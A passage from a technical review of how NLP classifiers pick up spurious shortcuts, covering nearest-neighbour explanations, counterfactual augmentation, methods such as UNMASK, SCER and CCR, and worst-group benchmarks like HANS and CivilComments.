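Wallace and colleagues measured each word's importance by removing it and recording the drop in conformity. Their classifier for language inference used 75 neighbours at each of two layers, or 150 in total. Suppose it predicts "contradiction" for the hypothesis "the pets are sleeping on the grass", and 141 of the neighbours have that label. The conformity is 141/150 = 0.94. If removing "sleeping" leaves 84 neighbours with the label, the conformity falls to 0.56, so the word's importance is 0.38. If removing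 "pets" leaves 138, its importance is 0.02.

The usual version of this test measures the drop in the classifier's confidence, which is a poor guide because networks are often confident even about meaningless text. Confidence also changes a little with almost any edit, whereas conformity changes only if the mix of labels among the neighbours does. On film reviews averaging 20 words, conformity highlighted 3.7 words per review and confidence highlighted 5.8. The extra words included irrelevant ones such as "fiction". However, conformity can miss real reasons for a prediction. If a review expresses praise in four ways, removing any one of them hardly changes the neighbours, so no word appears important.

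Replacing the classification head with nearest neighbours barely affected accuracy. It fell from 81.2% to 81.0% on SNLI and changed by at most 0.4 points on five other tasks.

Wallace and colleagues then checked how the method ranked the words that Gururangan and colleagues had identified as annotation artefacts in SNLI. A rank of 1 means that a word was the most important in its text.

| Word | Label | Average rank by conformity | Average rank by confidence |
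|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | contradiction | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| sleeping | contradiction | 1.64 | 2.34 |
| no | contradiction | 2.53 | 5.74 |
| tall | neutral | 1.09 | 2.61 |
| animal | entailment | 2.00 | 4.73 |
| outside | entailment | 4.08 | 4.80 |

Conformity ranked 14 of the 15 artefact words higher than confidence did, and the two methods tied on "nobody". This suggests that the classifier used the artefacts, but a high rank does not always indicate a fault. If the premise describes dogs at the edge of the ocean, "sleeping" is a good reason to predict a contradiction. The ranks would be stronger evidence if they came only from pairs in which the artefact word pointed to the wrong label.

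The method only counts the neighbours. When Wallace and colleagues read the retrieved film reviews and SNLI examples, they could not see why the network had treated them as similar.

### Voting by distance

Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, had more success examining the nearest neighbours. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa for language inference and stored the last-layer vector of the start marker for each training pair. They then rescaled every coordinate to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This keeps the few dominant dimensions that Timkey and van Schijndel found from determining which texts count as close.

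Closer neighbours have more influence on the vote. If $d_i$ is the squared distance to neighbour $i$, its weight is

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-d_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-d_j/T}},$$

where the sum covers the $k$ nearest neighbours and $T$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. Take three neighbours at squared distances 1, 2 and 3, the first labelled "contradiction" and the others "entailment". With $T = 1$ the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the single nearest pair outvotes the other two. With $T = 10$ they are 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, and "entailment" wins.

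Rajani and colleagues used the vote only as a fallback. They kept the head's most probable label if its probability was above a threshold, and otherwise took the neighbours' label. They chose the threshold on validation data, and it ranged from 0.40 to 0.96.

### A shortcut based on colours

To look for shortcuts, Rajani and colleagues read the neighbours of misclassified pairs. In one pair, the premise describes a man in a white shirt and an orange shirt jumping into the air, and the hypothesis is that his feet are not touching the ground. A BERT model fine-tuned on 1,666 SNLI pairs misclassified this pair as a contradiction. Its four nearest training pairs were all contradictions whose premises mentioned colours, as in purple shorts or an orange cone, and none of them involved jumping.

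Rajani and colleagues checked this suspicion with LIME, a tool that perturbs the words of a text and estimates how much each one affects the prediction. Colour words were among those with the most weight. This is good evidence that they influenced this prediction, but weaker evidence that BERT relies on them as a general shortcut. SNLI's premises are photo captions, which often mention the colour of people's clothes, so four neighbours could share this feature by chance. Their paper doesn't report how many of the 1,666 pairs mention colours, how many of those are contradictions, or how accurate BERT was on them.

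### A shortcut created by augmentation

The same method also revealed a side effect of one remedy for shortcuts. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked people to revise texts to fit a different label without making unnecessary changes. For example, changing "eating" to "drinking" in a hypothesis can turn entailment into contradiction. The rest of the text stays the same, so its spurious words appear under both labels. Classifiers trained on the combined original and revised texts were less sensitive to spurious features, such as mentions of a film's genre.

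With the revised pairs, Rajani and colleagues had 8,330 training examples, and BERT now classified the jumping man correctly. But it got some pairs wrong that it had previously classified correctly. In one pair, the hypothesis is that one man is dressed up for a night out and the other is not. BERT changed its answer from the correct label, "neutral", to "contradiction". The pair's four nearest neighbours all contained "not". Three were contradictions, and the fourth was labelled "entailment", apparently by mistake. On entailment pairs containing negation, accuracy was 10% lower with the augmented data than without.

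Rajani and colleagues attribute this to the word "not", which they say occurs about 37% of the time in the original training data and 60% in the augmented data. If these are shares of all training texts, "not" would have to appear in about two-thirds of the added pairs. That is hard to reconcile with *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021), which sorted the edits in this dataset by type and counted only 200 changes of negation among about 6,900. The figures may instead be the share of texts containing "not" that are contradictions.

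Joshi and He confirmed the shortcut. They found that augmentation increased the share of contradictions among pairs with negation. They also trained RoBERTa on original and augmented data of equal size, and tested it on pairs that contained a negation word but were not contradictions. Accuracy fell from 57.5% without augmentation to 49.6% with it on one test set, and from 63.3% to 55.7% on another. Repeated runs often differed by about four points, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but accuracy fell on both sets.

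The hypothesis about the jumping man also contains "not", but the augmented model correctly labelled it "entailment", so BERT had not simply learned that "not" means contradiction. The hypothesis's nearest neighbours were now other entailments with a negation, such as "The man and woman are not sitting".

Joshi and He blame a lack of variety in the edits. A feature that editors never change appears equally under both labels, so the classifier learns to ignore it even if it is genuine. They proved this for a linear model. In their setting, augmentation makes the model worse if the edited features account for less than about 77% of the genuine signal. They saw a similar effect in RoBERTa. After training on edits that only inserted words, it scored 55.0% on pairs whose edits changed a negation, compared with 69.3% after training on the same number of ordinary SNLI pairs.

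### Repairing predictions

The neighbours were much less useful for repairing the model. The table shows accuracy in per cent with the head alone and with the fallback. ANLI is a set of pairs that people wrote to fool earlier models, and HANS is the test set in which word overlap is misleading.

| Test data | BERT | BERT with fallback | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 75.7 | 75.8 | 82.8 | 82.8 |
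| SNLI, augmented | 70.5 | 71.0 | 76.8 | 77.3 |
| ANLI | 47.2 | 48.5 | 44.4 | 47.9 |
| HANS | 52.4 | 52.4 | 59.3 | 59.6 |

Rajani and colleagues emphasise the harder half of HANS, where the premise does not entail the hypothesis. The fallback raised BERT's accuracy on one of that half's three parts from 18.2% to 24.6%, still far below the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy rose by 2.1 points on another part and did not change on the third, for an average gain of about 2.8 points. Since BERT's accuracy on HANS as a whole stayed at 52.4%, it must have lost about as much on the pairs where entailment was correct. The fallback seems to have made BERT predict entailment less often without making it better at distinguishing the two kinds of pair.

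The colour example suggests why diagnosis worked better than repair. The four neighbours were informative because they had the same misleading feature as the test pair. But their labels also matched the model's wrong prediction, so a vote among them would have repeated the error. The fallback can help only where the neighbours are less biased than the classifier head, and both depend on the same representations.

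Neighbours did help correct the training data. Rajani and colleagues deliberately gave wrong labels to 10% of the 1,666 pairs. They flagged a training pair whenever it was the nearest neighbour of a validation pair and its label differed from BERT's prediction. Of the flagged pairs, 84% were mislabelled, and the method found 73% of the wrong labels. They would have had to inspect about 65% of the data to find as many by checking the pairs with the highest training loss.

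### Whether neighbours explain a prediction

One way to test whether a classifier chose a label because of the training texts nearest to the test text is to remove those texts and train again. Rajani and colleagues removed the 10% of training pairs that appeared most often as neighbours. BERT's accuracy fell by 4.6%, against 1.2% when they removed the same number at random. Frequently retrieved pairs therefore matter more than average to training as a whole, but the experiment doesn't show that any particular prediction depends on its own neighbours.

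In *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021) tested whether the prediction for an image changes when its nearest training images are removed. For each of 500 test images, they removed between 1 and 20 of these neighbours and retrained the network from scratch. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at most 1% of the predictions changed. On CIFAR-10, between 19% and 23% changed, but removing 20 neighbours had no more effect than removing one.

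The CIFAR-10 result probably has little to do with the neighbours. Deleting a single image from a training set of 50,000 is unlikely to change a fifth of the predictions. The average loss on the test images also fell after the removals, but it should have risen if the neighbours had supported the predictions. Ordinary variation between training runs is a more likely cause. Yadav and Chaudhuri could have measured that variation by removing random images, but they report no such comparison.

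*An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) included this control in a study of BERT. The researchers removed the training texts nearest to a test text, retrained the model, and measured how much the probability of the originally predicted label fell.

| Texts removed | Film reviews | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 50 at random | 0.03 | 0.04 |
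| 50 nearest | 0.03 to 0.07 | 0.09 to 0.11 |
| 500 at random | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 500 nearest | 0.43 to 0.54 | 0.27 to 0.31 |

The ranges cover three measures of similarity. Large groups of neighbours clearly support a prediction, but removing 50 makes little difference, and a person reading an explanation would see perhaps five. Part of the effect may come from the labels. The nearest texts mostly have the predicted label, so removing 500 of them makes that label rarer in the training data, which random removal does not. Removing 500 random texts with the predicted label would have been a stricter control.

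The study also supports using neighbours for diagnosis. When BERT wrongly predicted entailment on HANS, the nearest training pair had an average word overlap of 0.56, compared with 0.40 for random pairs. When the researchers instead found neighbours with Sentence-BERT, a general-purpose encoder not fine-tuned on the task, the average was only 0.39. The neighbours therefore exposed the word-overlap shortcut only when the researchers searched the fine-tuned classifier's own representations.

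Fine-tuned representations, however, can lose the differences between examples with the same label. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, merged the classes of datasets into two, trained networks to tell them apart, and checked whether the nearest training example came from the same original class as the test example. When they measured nearness by cosine similarity in the last layer, it did 64% of the time. Comparing gradients, which indicate how each example would change the network's parameters in training, raised this to 75%. So a neighbour may have the right label but be similar for no reason that a person would recognise, as Wallace and colleagues found.

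### Later uses with language models

Retrieval of similar training texts has since spread from classifiers to large language models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model with this retrieval built in, so that users can look up training data similar to a given output.

Recent tests give more reason not to treat such texts as causes. For *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so they knew which documents each fact came from. Searching by similarity in the final layer was a poor way to find those documents in every setting they tried. A simple search for shared words did well, partly because the invented names appeared in both the question and the right documents. Most gradient-based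 methods did badly until the team changed how it calculated the scores.

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 ways of scoring training texts across seven language models. They used one method's scores to predict which of two texts another method would rank higher. When one method was based on internal representations and the other on gradients, the predictions were right less than 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their models generated text, and the methods might agree more for classifiers. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) optimises the representations for estimating influence instead of using the model's existing ones.

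### Example neighbours and word neighbours

Whole examples can show patterns that don't appear in any single word. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) compared retrieving training examples with highlighting the important words in a test text. They retrieved most of the examples using gradients rather than distance, but a reader faces the same task either way.

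| Pattern | Dataset | Highlighted words | Retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings such as "8/10" | Film reviews | Found | Missed |
| Punctuation and words such as "you" | Offensive tweets | Found | Missed |
| Overlap between premise and hypothesis | HANS | Missed | Found |
| Questions of the form "Is X the same as Y?" | BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | Missed | Found |

Word neighbours would also miss the last two patterns. They have no labels or context, so they cannot reveal a mislabelled training text.

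The reader has to work out what retrieved examples have in common. Pezeshkpour and colleagues planted adjectives, first names or pronouns as shortcuts in film reviews and asked nine graduate students to find them. The students identified 3.7% of the shortcuts from retrieved examples, 31.6% from highlighted words and 47.0% from retrieved examples with the important words highlighted. The study was small, and the planted shortcuts were all single words, which favoured the methods that highlight words.

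Reading neighbours also requires a suitable text to start from, usually one that the classifier gets wrong. In Chew and colleagues' experiment with a planted correlation, validation data filtered in the same way as the training data would contain no negative reviews with "book", so a developer would have no such error to investigate. A search of the whole vocabulary does not need a starting text.

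When a shortcut does consist of words, a program can look for words that the neighbours share. Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish the training reviews nearest to a test review from the most distant ones, then listed the five words it relied on most. For 99% of test reviews containing a rating, the list included a number from 1 to 10. Highlighting words in the test reviews themselves picked out such a number for at most 78%.

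## Causal tests and worst-group benchmarks

A text's nearest neighbours may share a word that has no effect on the classifier's prediction. To test for an effect, researchers can edit the word out of texts without changing their correct labels and measure how much the predictions change. They can also divide the test texts into groups and measure accuracy on each group separately. If accuracy is low only where a suspected shortcut points to the wrong label, the classifier probably relies on that shortcut.

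Edits that preserve the label check that a classifier ignores spurious features. Edits that change the label are also useful, because they check that it responds to genuine ones. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, tested ordinary classifiers on texts that people had edited to change the label, and accuracy dropped by 10% to 37%.

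### What the benchmarks measure

Much of this research uses MultiNLI (MNLI), divided into the six groups that Sagawa and colleagues defined by label and negation. The group sizes in *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (Zhou and Zhu, 2024) show that 76% of the training pairs with a negation word are contradictions. Worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI therefore mainly measures how a classifier handles negation in the other 24%.

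HANS tests classifiers trained on MultiNLI for a different fault. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that such classifiers predict entailment in three situations:

- **Lexical overlap.** All the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise.
- **Subsequence.** The hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, as "The actor danced" is of "The doctor near the actor danced".
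- **Constituent.** The hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, as "The artist slept" is of "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

For each situation they wrote five templates where entailment is correct and five where it is not, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. HANS has only two labels, so predictions of "neutral" and "contradiction" both count as non-entailment. A classifier that always predicts entailment scores 50%. BERT almost always predicted entailment, and it was wrong on every pair where the hypothesis swapped the subject and object of the premise.

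MultiNLI provides little training signal against the lexical-overlap rule. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support the rule and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, so a classifier could treat them as exceptions to the rule.

CivilComments-WILDS is part of WILDS, a collection of benchmarks that test classifiers on data that differs from their training data. It has about 269,000 training comments, and its two labels and eight identities make 16 groups. By Zhou and Zhu's counts, 16% of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 8% of the rest. This correlation is much weaker than the ones Chew and colleagues planted. The labels are very unbalanced. A classifier that labelled every comment non-toxic would be 89% accurate overall but have a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Some studies,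 including *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (2024), merge the identities and score only four groups, so their results are not comparable with 16-group results.

### How UNMASK finds and tests features

UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava released in August 2026, looks for spurious features and then tests whether a classifier uses them. Language models do most of the work that people did in earlier studies:

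1. GPT-4o reads small batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any text. One rule for MultiNLI is true if the premise contains "always", "all" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never", "none" or "no".
2. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether each rule matches its description, and GPT-4o rewrites the faulty ones. A program then removes near-duplicates.
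3. A statistical test finds rules that are true unusually often under one label, with a threshold that allows for the number of rules tested. A rule must have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and pass again on the 30% of examples held back for replication. UNMASK keeps the ten best rules.
4. The program checks whether the classifier predicts the associated label too often when the rule is true but the correct label is different.
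5. GPT-4o rewrites texts to make the rule false while preserving the correct label. The program runs the rule again to confirm the change, and Qwen3-32B judges the label without seeing the original one.

The effect of a feature is the average change in the probability of its associated label $y$ between the original texts $x_i$ and the edited texts $x_i'$:

$$\overline{\Delta p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[p(y \mid x_i') - p(y \mid x_i)\bigr].$$

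A feature counts as used if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points and the drop is significant at the 0.01 level. GPT-4o generated 625 rules from 5,000 MultiNLI examples. After repairs and deduplication, 172 remained, and UNMASK kept ten.

### What BERT and RoBERTa use

BERT used nine of the ten features, and RoBERTa used six. Each model used the same features in all three of its training runs. The table shows seven of the features.

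| Feature | Label | Odds ratio | Average change (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | used | used |
| More than half of the words shared | entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | used | used |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | used | used |
| Negation word in hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | used | used |
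| "There", "is" or similar in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | used | not used |
| Absolute words of opposite meaning | contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | used | not used |
| "Always" or similar in premise, "never" or similar in hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | not used | not used |

The changes appear to be BERT's, since RoBERTa's were below 3 points for the three features that only BERT used. (Ravuru and Srivastava's introduction gives the odds ratio of 2.86 for "never" alone, but in their tables it belongs to the whole list of negation words.)

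They cite the last row as evidence that a model need not use a strong correlation in its data. The principle is sound, but this result is better described as inconclusive. The test had only 27 pairs of original and edited texts for this feature and, by their own calculation, a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size. BERT's average change of −7.4 points was also larger than its change for two of the features that count as used.

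An edit can also make the negation rule false without removing the negation. In one published example, the original hypothesis uses "neither" and "no one" to deny that temples in Nepal can take the pagoda form. The edited version uses "cannot" and "unknown" instead, which makes the rule false only because its word list includes "can't" but not "cannot". If BERT responds to negation in general, tests that use edits like this will underestimate the effect.

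The reported effects may also be overstated. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 preserved the label, including 45 of the 50 for language inference. The other five language inference edits were borderline, such as "never" softened to "rarely". If 10% of the edits changed the label and the classifier responded to the change, the average probability could fall by up to 10 points, as much as several of the reported effects. The original texts also came from the classifier's training data, so any rewording might have reduced its confidence. Rewording texts without removing the feature would have measured this. RoBERTa's small changes on some of the same edits suggest that these problems don't fully explain the reported effects.

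Many texts contained several of the features, and GPT-4o removed them together, so the figures are upper limits on the effect of any one feature. On CivilComments, both models used all ten features under this test. When the edits had to leave the other features in place, BERT still used nine.

### Why sentiment words failed the test

The largest effect on CivilComments came from insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing them lowered the probability BERT assigned to "toxic" by 67 points, compared with 43 for religious words and 49 for racial or ethnic ones. Insults are genuine signs of toxicity, so an editing test can show that a classifier uses a feature, but not whether the feature is spurious.

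On film reviews, UNMASK found no used features. It selected ten features for SST-2 and ten for IMDB, a collection of longer reviews. Only five from SST-2 and eight from IMDB occurred in enough texts to test, and removing them changed BERT's probabilities by an average of 0.26 and 0.67 points, respectively. Almost all the rules were lists of sentiment words, such as "superb", "excellent" and "wonderful". Ravuru and Srivastava regard this outcome as correct, because these words express the sentiment that the task measures.

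That reasoning explains why the words are not spurious, but probably not why their effects are tiny, since a good sentiment classifier should use them. A likelier reason is that the edited reviews still expressed the same opinion in other words. IMDB reviews average 231 tokens, so a classifier that loses "superb" usually has plenty of other evidence.

The result therefore doesn't refute Chew and colleagues' method of detecting spurious words by their neighbours. UNMASK's rules include neither "Spielberg" nor the words that the method found in SST-2, such as "default" and "bottom". Ravuru and Srivastava also tested a single BERT model, whereas Chew and colleagues studied RoBERTa. But editing names such as "Spielberg" out of reviews could provide the evidence still missing for neighbourhood detection.

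### Using the rules as group labels

UNMASK also uses its rules to reduce reliance on the features. Each rule splits each label's training examples into those with the feature and those without, so people don't have to supply group labels. Ravuru and Srivastava drew equal numbers of examples from these groups and used them for several remedies, including DFR, which retrains only the classification head.

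Another remedy, product of experts, trains a simple model whose only inputs are whether each rule is true. During training, it multiplies this model's probabilities by the main classifier's and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose the simple model assigns the correct label a probability of 90% and the main classifier assigns it 50%. The combined probability is 90%, so the loss is 0.11 instead of 0.69, and the main classifier learns little from an example that the shortcut explains. A weighted version also weights examples from rare groups more heavily.

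The table shows accuracy on HANS and worst-group accuracy on CivilComments, in per cent.

| Training | HANS, BERT | HANS, RoBERTa | CivilComments, BERT | CivilComments, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.4 | 74.5 | 59.0 | 55.7 |
| DFR | not given | not given | 71.8 | 72.1 |
| DFR groups, whole model retrained | 56.8 | 76.7 | 67.0 | 71.8 |
| Product of experts | 63.8 | 78.0 | 66.0 | 64.9 |
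| Product of experts, weighted | 65.0 | 78.6 | 64.7 | 61.8 |

The weighted product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.41% to 64.99%. But where entailment was the wrong answer, BERT still followed the rules of thumb most of the time, scoring 55% on lexical overlap, 19% on subsequences and 35% on constituents. The lexical overlap score varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 18.5 points.

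Of the four remedies, DFR did best on CivilComments, and the method that had done best on HANS did worst. DFR raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 58.97% to 71.84%, slightly above the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues had reached with human group labels. Average accuracy fell by only 1.6 points. On MultiNLI, however, the same procedure lowered BERT's worst-group accuracy from 62.1% to 37.9%.

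Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that a new head can't correct syntactic patterns spread over three labels, but Kirichenko and colleagues improved worst-group performance on MultiNLI with a new head, using examples that the encoder had not trained on. UNMASK takes its balanced examples from the encoder's own training data, which could explain its failure on MultiNLI, although the same practice did no visible harm on CivilComments.

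The ranking of the models also changed between benchmarks. RoBERTa scored 22 points higher than BERT on HANS with standard training, but 3 points lower on the worst group of CivilComments. A model or remedy that does well against one shortcut may therefore do badly against another, so developers need a test with a shortcut similar to the one they expect.

### False alarms and missed abuse

A gain in worst-group accuracy on CivilComments doesn't always mean that a classifier relies less on identity words. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 60% of the toxic comments that mention Christians and 96% of the non-toxic ones. Lowering the probability threshold for labelling a comment toxic might change these figures to 72% and 84%. The lowest accuracy would rise by 12 points, but balanced accuracy, the average of the two, would still be 78%.

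Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, found that worst-group accuracy on this benchmark mostly tracks how often a model answers "toxic". They studied instruction-following language models, but the calculation is the same for a fine-tuned classifier. In UNMASK's experiments, the worst group under standard training was toxic comments about Christians, so the main error was failing to detect abuse. Ravuru and Srivastava also tried DFR with groups based on ten single-word insults and no identity words. This raised worst-group accuracy to 64.8%, though results varied widely between runs. Part of the gain from UNMASK's rules may likewise come from training on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments. An experiment that balanced only the labels would measure how much.

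The choice of rules also affected which errors the classifier made. With a product of experts, UNMASK's rules gave a worst-group accuracy of 66.0%, compared with 69.3% for the ten insults. Compared with the average of three simpler ways of choosing features, UNMASK's rules made the classifier more accurate on non-toxic comments for each of the eight identities (by up to 6.1 points) and less accurate on toxic ones (by up to 5.9 points). It therefore wrongly flagged fewer comments in which people mention their religion or sexuality, but missed more abuse. The average accuracy over all 16 groups was within 0.6 points of the alternatives, so the choice of rules depends on which error matters more.

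Worst-group scores are less certain when the groups are small. In UNMASK's tests on MultiNLI, the worst group contained only 87 pairs, so a single pair changes the score by 1.1 points, and sampling error alone is about 4.5 points. Picking the best of many results adds to the uncertainty. On CivilComments, Marchenko and Somov compared 36 instructions with their starting point. The best instruction improved the lowest balanced accuracy of any identity group by 1.9 points, but chance alone would have given the best of 36 an average gain of 2.7 points.

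### Older remedies: group DRO and JTT

Newer methods usually compare themselves with two older ones. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues applied to large networks, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta),$$

where $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss on group $g$. It needs some limit on training, because a network that fits every example perfectly has almost no loss on any group. With training stopped early, group DRO raised BERT's worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI from 66.0% to 77.7%. Without early stopping, the gain was only 0.7 points. *Just Train Twice* (2021), or JTT, avoids the group labels that group DRO needs. It trains a classifier normally, then trains another that gives more weight to the examples the first one got wrong. This works only if the first classifier makes enough errors.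 Ravuru and Srivastava left JTT out of their CivilComments tests because BERT made errors on only about 3% of the examples.

### SCER: separating two directions

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, add a penalty to group DRO that acts on the representations. Their method, SCER, calculates the average representation of each group. Suppose these averages are as follows:

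| | With negation | Without negation |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | (3, 2) | (3, 0) |
| Entailment | (1, 2) | (1, 0) |

Within each label, negation changes the average by (0, 2), which is the spurious direction. The averages differ between labels by (2, 0), which is the core direction. SCER penalises the classification head for relying on the spurious direction and rewards it for relying on the core one. Because the encoder is trained at the same time, the penalty can also bring the groups within each label closer together.

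In a simplified model, Park and colleagues prove that the worst group's error rate is normally

$$\Phi\left(\frac{S - C}{2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $S$ and $C$ measure how strongly the head responds to the spurious and core differences. With $S = 1$ and $C = 3$, the error is 16%. Reducing $S$ to 0 lowers it to 7%.

SCER's published formula for the directions takes the absolute value of each coordinate, so if negation changed the average by (2, −2), SCER would record (2, 2). Because these vectors are at right angles, the penalty would miss a head that relied on the actual change.

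SCER reached a worst-group accuracy of 74.0% on CivilComments and 76.8% on MultiNLI, compared with 70.6% and 76.0% for group DRO. A method that trains on mixtures of examples scored 73.7% on CivilComments, so SCER's lead over it there is well within the variation between runs. SCER also relies on knowing the groups. When Ravuru and Srivastava supplied SCER with UNMASK's rules instead of human labels, BERT reached 67.1%.

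### CCR: testing each feature of the representation

Zhou and Zhu's causally calibrated robust classifier (CCR) needs no group labels in the training data. It first fine-tunes BERT with a penalty on correlations among the 128 numbers that the classification head receives, so that each carries separate information. It then freezes the encoder and retrains the head with two changes to the loss.

The first change gives more weight to examples that the original classifier got wrong. If it got 900 examples of one label right and 100 wrong, each of the 100 counts nine times as much as each of the 900. The second change estimates how necessary and sufficient each of the 128 features is for the correct prediction by setting them to zero one at a time. If setting a feature to zero lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.9 to 0.3, the probability that the feature is both necessary and sufficient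 is at least 0.6. The loss is lower when this probability is higher.

These values describe what the classifier depends on, which may not be what determines the true label. A shortcut that is right for most training examples is also necessary for many correct predictions, so it could get a high value. The published formula also seems to contain a mistake, because it subtracts the probability of a wrong label after removal instead of the probability of the correct label. In the example, this gives 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. A feature whose removal changed nothing would get 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the program uses this formula, it rewards heads that don't depend on any single feature.

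CCR nevertheless did well on both benchmarks. The table gives worst-group accuracy for BERT in per cent.

| Method | Source | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Zhou and Zhu | 57.4 | 67.9 |
| JTT | Zhou and Zhu | 69.3 | 72.6 |
| CCR | Zhou and Zhu | 70.7 | 75.2 |
| DFR | Zhou and Zhu | 70.1 | 74.7 |
| Group DRO | Zhou and Zhu | 69.9 | 77.7 |
| Standard training | Park and colleagues | 63.7 | 66.8 |
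| Group DRO | Park and colleagues | 70.6 | 76.0 |
| SCER | Park and colleagues | 74.0 | 76.8 |

Zhou and Zhu ran each of their experiments only once and took the other methods' figures on these benchmarks from an earlier paper, so CCR's small leads over DFR are not reliable. The results for standard training on CivilComments differ by more than 6 points between the two sources, so CCR and SCER can't be ranked against each other from this table.

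An experiment with planted writing styles shows what each part of CCR contributes. A language model rewrote the Yelp reviews used for training, mostly in the style of Hemingway for low ratings and Shakespeare for high ratings. Standard training gave a worst-group accuracy of 85.0%. Separating the features raised it to 86.6%. Adding either of two changes to the loss raised it to 87.0%, and adding both raised it to 88.7%.

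### No test of NFL on these benchmarks

No published study appears to test NFL on MultiNLI, HANS or CivilComments-WILDS. Chew and colleagues tested its robustness only with planted words and did not report accuracy for the identity groups in their Jigsaw comments. The studies of UNMASK, SCER and CCR do not include NFL in their comparisons.

Izmailov and colleagues' results with a frozen BERT suggest that NFL-F would fail on MultiNLI. The penalty in NFL-CP is more promising, since Utama and colleagues used a similar penalty to reduce reliance on word overlap. HANS would be an especially informative test because its shortcuts involve the relation between two sentences. Keeping each word close to its original neighbours might do nothing to prevent such shortcuts.

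## Large language models used as classifiers

Chew and colleagues studied encoders with little more than 100 million parameters, fine-tuned on tens of thousands of labelled texts. A large language model can classify a text without fine-tuning. The user describes the task in a prompt, sometimes with a few labelled examples, and the model outputs a label. In RoBERTa, the neighbours of "movie" changed during fine-tuning. Without that stage, any shortcut must come from the prompt or the model's earlier training.

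### Shortcuts without task training

Prompted models respond to irrelevant features. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering* (October 2026), Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner asked Llama 3.1 8B whether hospital discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases. They ran every summary twice, changing one gender word in the prompt, and used only diseases for which they considered gender irrelevant to the diagnosis. The share of answers that changed ranged from 9.7% to 53.5% depending on the disease, and was highest for hypertension. Some of these changes may come from a general sensitivity to wording, since a model of this size can change its answer after almost any small edit.

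Asking the model to reason step by step did not help. It corrected 35.7% of the wrong answers but made 47.5% of the right ones wrong, and there were many more right answers to begin with.

A user's opinion can have an even larger effect. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (October 2026), Matton, Picard and colleagues had six models from the Gemma 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, grade solutions to mathematics problems. Each solution came with a remark, such as "I think this solution is correct", that usually pointed to the wrong grade. The researchers measured AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random correct solution above a random incorrect one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Without fine-tuning, the models averaged 0.113, so they mostly followed the remark. The same models averaged 0.762 when they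 had to tell attorneys from paralegals and gender was the misleading feature.

### Sentence pairs with the nouns removed

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested larger models on natural language inference in November 2026. For *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), they deleted whole classes of words from the sentence pairs, or shuffled the words, and measured how much of each model's performance survived. If $s$ is accuracy and $c$ is the accuracy of guessing, the share retained is

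$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{corrupted}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c}.$$

OLMo 3 32B scored 89.3% on intact MultiNLI pairs and kept 70% of its above-chance accuracy when the nouns were removed. Guessing among three labels gives 33.3%, so it scored about 72.5% on the pairs without nouns. A person would struggle to label many of these pairs.

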